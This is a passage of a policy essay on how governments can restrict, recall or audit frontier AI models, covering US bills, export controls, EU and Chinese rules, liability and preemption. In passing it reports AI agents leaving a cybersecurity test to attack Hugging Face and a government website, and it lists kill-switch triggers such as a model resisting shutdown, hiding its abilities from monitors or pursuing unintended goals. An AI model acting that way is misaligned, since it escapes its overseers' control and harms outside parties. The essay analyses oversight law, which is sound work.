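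Mayer Brown doubts that either provision extends this far. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A rule about the spies of a few countries is also an odd basis for a licence that covered all foreigners.

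Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the directive less than three weeks after issuing it, which made a ruling less likely and left the government free to claim the same power again.

The government can also limit a model's release by asking the developer, without issuing an order. On 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company called this a "short-term step". A request leaves a court even less to review, because the company can say that it agreed.

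### Recall in Europe, filing in China

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission a clearer power to restrict or recall a model. But the Commission had not announced any use of it by 4 December 2026, and nobody knows how much evidence the EU's courts would expect if a provider challenged a decision.

China intervenes before the public can use a model. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Although this is formally only a filing, officials review the material and companies generally wait for acceptance before launching, so the procedure works much like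 a licence.

Even in China, the company does much of the safety work. Under TC260-003, a technical standard from 2024, the company either tests its own model or hires someone else to do it, using at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. Many of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination and privacy, so passing is weak evidence about whether a model could carry out a cyberattack.

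The Measures also do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they would not have covered agents in an internal test, like those that attacked Hugging Face. China's system shows that a state can hold back a launch, but a model can also become dangerous at other points.

### Two bills in Congress

Two American bills would replace improvised orders with a written procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. Section 8 of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines as one that is present or impending. The definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's.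 An order could cover training and internal use as well as public release.

Suppose Commerce used this power against Birch, the imaginary developer with the vague safety framework, on 1 March. The case would proceed as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. Birch normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but not if the danger is too close.
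2. Birch has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The department must show Birch the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary must decide by 10 April if Birch applies on the last day.
4. The provisional order lapses by 15 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which requires a written finding of fact.
5. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

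Birch could challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Until then, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar episode under the FRONTIER Act might end before a judge considered the evidence. The hearing offers some protection in the meantime, but the Secretary chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision.

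The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue over any order that bypassed it, but the bill would not give that right to customers such as Legion LegalTech. The clause looks like a response to the events of June, but it might not have prevented them. Commerce's stated reason for acting was the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could argue that the clause does not cover an order made on that ground. The success of that argument would depend largely on whether a court examined if the stated reason was the real one.

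Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weak safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. The emergency power does not cover this. A regulator that must prove a catastrophe is near may wait too long. With milder powers, it could start by restricting a single capability.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, has a different trigger. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model that:

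- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the government could shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because an incident must already have occurred. It is also broader in one way, because three of the four kinds of incident need not involve any harm or danger to the public. Read literally, the fourth kind could include an agent that books the wrong flight because it is pursuing the wrong goal. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate, which should prevent the most unreasonable uses.

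The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have claimed this exclusion. The government could argue in reply that a test stops being structured when the agents leave it. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which supports the government, but it does not define "other structured testing". Congress could settle the question by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test.

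| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Proof | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence | Secretary of Commerce | No public standard | Lawsuit claiming that Commerce exceeded its authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of the Act or a systemic risk | European Commission | Must show that the restriction is necessary | EU courts |
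| China's Interim Measures | Public launch of a service that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration | The company's assessment, which officials review | No special route; general administrative law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Hearing, then a federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Determination that an incident occurred | Reconsideration within five days, then a federal appeals court |

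A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and up to $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act. These sums are much closer to a large developer's revenue than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act would also allow prison sentences of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully breaks an order. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials confirm a shutdown through audits, technical data or inspections.

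Shutting down a widely used model can cause harm. If hospitals rely on it to summarise patients' notes, a sudden stop could delay treatment. The AI Kill Switch Act would direct officials to consider whether an order would disrupt critical infrastructure, and to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act would let an order apply only to certain users or purposes. Neither bill can do much about a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

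Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible vote on a combined AI package in December, as Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 18 November, Crowell & Moring still listed both bills as proposals, and the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

### Criteria, reasons and recourse

For now, the executive can act as it did in June. In October, the Cato Institute complained that the government could take a model off the market without meeting set criteria, publishing its reasons or giving the company a way to appeal. It was also alarmed when Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A company that fears an unspecified punishment may feel forced to sign a "voluntary" agreement. Cato also worries that a president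 could call a model dangerous when the real objection is to the political views in its output.

Cato overstates the lack of recourse a little, since Commerce's letter cited legal provisions and a customer sued. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the federal law normally used to challenge agency decisions. A company mostly has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, because showing that the decision was unreasonable is not enough. Without published findings, it may also struggle to show what the decision was based on.

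A government has a good case for acting fast and in secret. If a model can find unknown flaws in hospital or banking software, a month's notice gives attackers a month to use it. Publishing the method that defeats its safeguards would teach more people to defeat them. Some evidence may come from spies. A court may also need weeks to understand a technical dispute that officials have to settle in a day.

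These reasons justify explaining a decision late, and may justify explaining it only to some people, but they do not justify never explaining it to anyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could act before explaining itself, but it would have to send the order and its basis to congressional committees within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. It would also publish final orders with sensitive details removed. Provisional orders, which come with the least proof, would stay unpublished unless somebody chose to release them.

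In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Developers have an obvious interest in clear limits on such orders. The public also benefits, because a government that must state its criteria can be criticised for failing to act when a model meets them.

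### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The investor David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

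The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to complete its work, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. It will go to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to report breaches and attempts to get around safeguards.

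Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would leave industry as the main manager of risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The charter calls for ways to improve the federal response under existing powers, so it does not begin with whether new powers are necessary. Clayton expects mechanisms to emerge through dialogue and has pointed to how financial regulators handle risk. That comparison is slightly awkward because financial regulators can examine and penalize banks, while the task force mainly advises.

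The task force has still put public pressure on companies, warning them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Trahan objected that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. The president can extend or dissolve such a body, and the task force's charter allows its functions to move to another agency.

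The members also combine roles that a statute might separate. Ferguson helps lead a body that works with developers, while his commission investigates some of them. Michael can help negotiate voluntary commitments after saying what may happen to companies that do not cooperate. Combining these roles may make the government's policy more consistent, but a company that receives a demand cannot easily tell whether it comes from an adviser, an investigator or somebody threatening a sanction.

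At its first official meeting, the task force commissioned a risk assessment from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on three subjects, including "model control and accountability". The council includes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, according to *Trump Recruits Tech Titans for AI Advisory Council*. All three companies signed the Accord. Sacks co-chairs the council, so he has a part in both the council and the task force. The American Institute of Physics observed that the council's members seemed more narrowly focused on technology development than those of earlier councils.

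The government has asked a council that includes leaders of frontier developers how it should hold those developers to account. These leaders know the technology, and the council may write a tough report, but they have a conflict of interest. The government could reduce this problem by publishing the assessment, recording who took part in each section, and inviting a response from experts with no stake in the companies.

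### When the regulator gets it wrong

Suppose officials test a model, accept the developer's weak safeguards and say nothing, and someone then uses the model to help attack a hospital. The victims can try to sue the developer, but a suit against the government will rarely succeed.

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for the negligence of its employees. Its discretionary-function exception excludes decisions that involve official discretion, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the exception to aircraft certification. A lavatory fire on a Boeing 707 had killed most of the people on board, and the claimants argued that the aviation regulator had certified the plane carelessly. The regulator had left most of the safety work to the manufacturer and checked only some of it.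 The court held that deciding how much to check was a policy choice that judges should not revisit in a negligence case.

The exception does not cover an official who skips a step that the law requires. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that the government had licensed it without first receiving the required test data. The Supreme Court let the case continue because officials had no discretion to ignore that requirement.

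Under these two cases, a government that tests AI models voluntarily, with no fixed procedure, faces very little risk of liability. If Congress required officials to run particular tests before a release, a victim could at least argue that officials had failed to run them. Immunity serves a purpose, since regulators who feared a lawsuit after every accident might refuse to approve anything or avoid inspecting. But if the developer is bankrupt, immunity may leave victims with nobody to compensate them.

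The FRONTIER Act would also protect the private organisations it licenses to verify developers' safeguards from liability. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A verifier that had followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance would not be liable. So if a careless verifier approved bad safeguards and officials relied on its report, neither the verifier nor the officials would usually owe the victims anything.

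Other institutions have to hold officials to account. Legislatures can call them to testify, cut their budgets and change the law. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX criticised the regulator as well as Boeing, and Australia's parliament obtained the emails that exposed officials' delays over the Medicare breach. But legislators need to learn that something went wrong before they can respond, and they have little to ask about when the testing framework is secret.

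Inspectors general, who work inside federal departments, can examine an agency's records and report to Congress, but they cannot reverse the agency's decisions. Their independence is also limited, as President Trump showed when he dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

Courts review government action more readily than inaction. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A developer may therefore sue if an official orders a safe model offline, but an official who leaves a dangerous model running will mostly face criticism afterwards. This imbalance favours leaving models alone. A law could partly correct it by requiring officials to respond in writing, within a deadline, to a serious warning from a government tester or auditor.

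### Staff who move between government and industry

Regulators may also go easy on companies they used to work for, or would like to work for. Economists call it capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Capture can happen without bribery, because people who have spent years in the same companies and institutes often share assumptions.

The Carnegie report on SB 53 by Singer and colleagues names 18 writers and advisers and discloses who changed jobs during or after the work. Two went to developers, one to the California office that receives incident reports, two to the funder Coefficient Giving, and one to another research institute. Of the two who joined developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the expert study behind SB 53, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball went to OpenAI. Ball had earlier advised the White House on AI policy and proposed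 legal protection for developers that agreed to private oversight.

People move between government and AI developers in both directions. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining Britain's AI Security Institute as research director in 2024. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute, took advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity.

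None of this proves that anybody gave a company special treatment. Ball published his proposal before joining OpenAI, and a former developer may be best able to notice what a developer's report leaves out. The available evidence covers only a handful of well-known people, so it cannot show how common such moves are. To find signs of capture, researchers would have to compare officials' decisions, for example by checking whether those with industry backgrounds ask for less evidence or close more cases without action.

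A ban on hiring from developers would leave governments with few people who understand frontier models. Governments could instead keep new officials out of decisions about a recent employer, make them sell their shares in it, and impose a waiting period before officials take a job with a company they supervised. Waiting periods make public jobs less attractive, particularly when developers pay several times a government salary, so a government that wants strict rules may have to pay its experts more.

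## The case for voluntary duties and the case for statutory ones

Events in 2026 gave people reasons to distrust both the government and the companies. The Commerce Department forced a model off the market for 18 days without publishing its evidence, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice that its agent had broken into a government website. The Trump administration wants developers to regulate themselves under one light national standard, while its critics want Congress to impose mandatory duties.

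### What voluntary duties do well

When the companies signed the Accord, President Trump promised "tremendous self-regulation". The Cato Institute supports this approach on the grounds that companies and officials can revise an agreement as models change, and that auditors may find a flaw in a company's procedures before anyone is hurt. Developers can also hire an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, the audit record could help a court decide whether the developer was reckless or nobody had foreseen the danger.

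Speed is a good argument for voluntary duties. The Accord's first deadlines fell 93 days after the signing. Illinois passed its audit law in July 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028. A voluntary scheme can therefore put duties in place while legislators work. But its early start doesn't show that companies will still be complying in three years, when an audit might delay an important release.

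Defenders of self-regulation also say that developers understand their models best and that detailed rules soon go out of date. These arguments are convincing against a law that prescribes a particular test, but much less convincing against planning laws like SB 53, which let the developer choose the test. Even planning laws have some parts that go out of date, however, such as thresholds based on computing power.

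Competition with China is a third argument. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. But Houchin was promoting a federal bill with binding duties, so her argument favours uniform rules over voluntary ones. China itself requires official review before a public launch. Some duties would also slow American developers more than others. A yearly audit would hardly slow a company that spends billions on training, while a mandatory one-month wait before every release could use up much of a short lead.

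Finally, the Accord sets no limits on the state's power, though voluntary duties are supposed to. Cato itself asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether officials could respond to a bad one with export controls. A statute could settle both questions. People who fear arbitrary government therefore have a reason to want some legislation, provided it restrains officials as well as developers.

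### Why critics want a statute

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, compares AI companies' promises with Meta's. Around 2018, Meta began setting up its own oversight of its social networks. Khan says these measures seemed designed mainly to keep regulators away. She says jury trials later revealed that the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Meta's record with social networks can't establish what AI developers will do, but it is a reason an outsider might want the power to demand documents instead of relying on what a company chooses to publish.

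The developers' own conduct is better evidence that competition leads them to abandon voluntary promises. Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause because it did not want to stop alone while less careful rivals continued. A law binding every developer in a country would remove much of that problem there, but they would still face foreign competitors.

A statute would also cover companies that refuse to sign the Accord. Cato suggests that courts might eventually hold new developers to the Accord's terms as the industry's standard of care, but concedes that this could be slow. It would happen only after somebody had been harmed and sued.

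The democratic argument is that people outside the companies bear much of the risk and should have a say in how much of it is acceptable. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written for the Brookings Institution, Tom Wheeler focuses on getting AI laboratories to make decisions in the public interest. Khan says a democracy can't leave the course of such powerful technologies to "a handful of private actors". Many Americans seem to agree that the government should do more. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

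But passing a law doesn't necessarily mean the government sets the limits. SB 53, for example, lets each developer choose its own. Khan proposes going further, with compulsory testing, independent supervision and possibly the break-up of the largest AI companies. She also wants officials to use existing laws on defective products, negligence and deception straight away.

Khan's criticisms of American government suggest that her plan would be hard to carry out. She writes that money has distorted Congress, courts go easy on corporate lawbreaking, and the executive has stopped enforcing laws against the wealthy. If she is right, a new statute could go unenforced too. Letting several bodies enforce it, such as state attorneys general as well as federal authorities, would reduce this danger.

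### Do the big developers want rules that suit them?

By July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They also wanted one US-led system rather than separate rules in each state. Sceptics suspect that large companies support regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't.

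A yearly audit costing $1 million would take about 6% of the revenue of a company with $17 million in sales, but less than 0.1% for a company with billions. Large companies can also send staff to every meeting where officials and industry write the standards. Cato makes a similar complaint about the Accord, under which smaller developers had no part in shaping rules that may eventually govern them.

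The usual reply is that a rule can benefit both a company and the public. The people who build these models may understand the danger, and outside testing could reveal embarrassing flaws in their own products. Legislators can also exempt small companies. The federal and state frontier laws discussed here place their heaviest duties on developers with large revenues, so a start-up that adapts someone else's model would avoid most of the cost.

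Legislators can learn most from a company's support for a rule when the rule would burden the company. Accepting a test that could delay its next model is a real concession. OpenAI's support for the Illinois proposal to limit liability for catastrophes is much easier to explain by self-interest. The charge therefore seems weak as an objection to size-based safety duties in general. It is stronger where developers write the technical standards, or where they ask Congress to remove stricter state laws in exchange for federal rules they could accept.

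### Turning the Accord into law

One compromise is to keep the Accord's four layers but make them compulsory. Its signatories have acknowledged that this might make sense over time, so it would be awkward for them to call the duties impractical.

But copying the Accord's vague text into a statute would achieve little. Congress would have to decide which companies the law covers, what an auditor must examine, who reads the report, and what happens if a company ignores it. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the leading House bill, already specifies several of these details.

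| Layer of the Accord | Closest duty in the FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | A published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements |
| Internal team | Internal governance practices; the auditor assesses whether responsible senior staff have enough power |
| External auditor | A yearly audit, plus a government-licensed verifier for the largest developers |
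| Independent board committee | None |

### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different compromise on 14 July 2026. He wants a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website on AI law, quotes his essay and notes that Mark Thomas had made a similar proposal in the publication Lawfare. Under Hassabis's plan, the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Industry would provide most of the money, which would have to cover skilled staff and computing power for large tests.

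Developers would at first share models with the proposed watchdog voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The watchdog would write testing methods and work with federal agencies and national laboratories to apply them. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* explains that a frontier model would eventually have to pass these tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reports that the watchdog could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if models became too dangerous. A coordinated slowdown would address Anthropic's fear of pausing alone.

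FINRA regulates its own industry, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has extensive power over it under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934:

- Most brokers that deal with the public must join FINRA, so they can't avoid its rules by leaving.
- FINRA files its rules with the SEC, which usually invites public comment and must approve significant changes. The SEC can also amend the rules itself.
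- The SEC can inspect FINRA, remove its officers for misconduct and revoke its registration.
- A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not exercise so much power without government review. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the market would face the same objection unless a public agency could quickly review its decisions.

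The administration appears interested. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount for the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune (2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that the SEC would oversee the new body. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission also supervises a self-regulatory body, for futures traders. Fortune overlooks this when it says that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such bodies. But Congress gave both agencies authority over financial firms, so a body that could bind AI developers would probably need a new statute.

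The comparison with finance has other weaknesses. FINRA regulates about 3,000 firms, so no single firm pays for much of its work. If six AI developers shared the cost of a standards body equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget. A compulsory fee would stop them from threatening to withhold that money, but in the voluntary phase a developer could leave. The SEC also knows far more about securities than about AI, and might not understand the work of the testers it supervised. Like any auditor, the new body would lack an agreed measure of whether a model is safe enough to release.

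The plan would still improve on the Accord in two ways. One body would test every participating developer, so none could shop around for a lenient auditor. And if Congress copied the whole FINRA model, a public agency would be accountable for the standards.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring dates its introduction to June 2026, but LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives 23 July, the same day Obernolte's office announced it. The June date probably refers to the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that the two representatives released on 4 June.

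The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Those that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | A public safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular reports on internal risks |
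| Very large frontier developer | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The spending test would capture some companies with large investments and modest sales that SB 53's heavier duties miss. A laboratory with billions from investors and no customers would still avoid the upper tiers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to act if smaller models became dangerous.

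The yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. Birch, the imaginary developer that promised only "safeguards proportionate to the risk", could pass the audit and still fail the verifier's review. Birch would still choose its verifier, but the Under Secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or approved inadequate safeguards. The verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and Birch at the same time, so Birch couldn't hold it back or tone it down first.

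The bill counts safeguards as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier thinks a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. Many people would reject that gamble, especially if the benefits went to the company's customers and the damage fell on everyone else. No one can yet estimate either figure with much confidence. But the test would at least make verifiers state a judgement that developers now mostly make in private.

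If the verifier found a serious weakness, Birch would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on the plan. The bill would penalise Birch for failing to respond, but it doesn't clearly penalise leaving the weakness in place after a response. The Under Secretary's rules could require corrections in some cases.

The bill's incident-reporting rules are stricter than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe an incident had occurred, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent danger to life. The bill also counts loss of control over a model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. If OpenAI knew enough on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July.

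Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and could sue for penalties themselves, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority.

### What Section 9(b) would do to state laws

In exchange for these federal duties, Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. According to the sponsors' summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

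A court might read "new" to mean either obligations beyond the federal ones or obligations that a state adopts after the bill becomes law. SB 53 would survive under the second reading, contrary to the summary.

The clause also covers more companies than the bill's duties do. It protects every AI developer from state rules in the three areas, while the federal duties apply only to developers whose models reach 10^26 operations. So a state could not require a developer of smaller models to report on catastrophic risks, and no federal rule would require it either.

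States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, protect children, regulate deployers and set rules for their own use of AI. California's unfair-competition and nuisance claims against OpenAI rest on general laws, so they would probably be unaffected. A state could arguably set a direct safety standard, since Section 9 doesn't list such standards among its three areas. But the state could not require developers to report on their compliance or to hire someone to check it.

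### How the fight over state laws reached this point

The Senate had already rejected a much broader ban, voting 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump kept pressing for what he called "one Federal Standard", and on 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

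NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that companies need certainty and that only Congress can provide it. Soon after Trump signed his executive order, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, pointed out that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration can sue, withhold money if Congress has allowed it to, or try to persuade state legislators.

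The White House tried persuasion in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, had proposed HB 286. The bill, which resembled SB 53, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and some would also have needed plans to protect children. It passed a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate.

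Fiefia told NPR that the White House had not explained its objection. The letter had no legal force, so nobody could appeal it, and Utah's legislators remained responsible for dropping the bill. Fiefia is a Republican, which also complicates the claim that state regulation is a Democratic project. In June he challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won 69.5% of the vote, though his AI bill may have had little to do with the result.

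The same month, 203 state legislators, including 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove preemption from the Great American AI Act, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, was narrower, but its preemption had no end date.

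Industry groups reply that a patchwork of state laws wastes money. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, but few of the 131 that states enacted in 2025 regulate frontier safety. The frontier laws in California and New York are similar, so frontier developers still face fairly little variation between states. That variation could grow if California sets its own safety baselines and other states choose different ones.

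### The November elections and Trahan's rewrite

The midterm elections in November gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, so the poll is weak evidence of support for any particular safety law. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal safety standards that outsiders verify, with fines for companies that break them.

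On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would turn the federal rules into a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. As of 29 November she had not released the full text.

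A federal minimum would be easy to apply to a single number, such as the deadline for incident reports. A 72-hour federal deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, so it would apply. Whole laws are harder to compare. The FRONTIER Act has stricter reporting rules than SB 53 but doesn't cover whistleblowers, some of whom SB 53 protects. If courts compared each provision separately, California could keep its whistleblower rules and lose its reporting deadline, but the result of comparing the laws as a whole would be hard to predict. The new text will need to specify which method applies and who decides.

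This version would give developers less certainty, because any state could still add requirements. But states could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress, and a weak federal law couldn't override a stronger state one. This seems the better trade-off while nobody knows which safeguards work, though a company facing several contradictory audit rules could fairly complain.

*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued before the election that preemption would need bipartisan compromise. The new Democratic majorities can't pass a federal minimum without Republican votes either, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If neither side gives way, state laws will remain in force, and the White House can keep fighting them one at a time.

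### Britain tests models but has no frontier law

Britain has a strong testing body, AISI, but no law that specifically requires frontier developers to submit models for testing, publish safety frameworks or report critical safety incidents. Even without such a law, AISI exposed GPT-6 Astra's tendency to attack outside software projects.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The committee's proposal is broader than a frontier safety law, and the government doesn't have to accept it.

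Parliament has reasonable grounds to wait. Developers may speak more openly to researchers who can't fine them, and AISI can change its tests without new legislation. A strict British law might also lead companies to release models elsewhere first. But Parliament could preserve much of that openness by separating testing from enforcement, as British aviation does by having one body investigate accidents and another regulate airlines. AISI could keep its research role and send its findings to a regulator, which would have to respond to serious ones.

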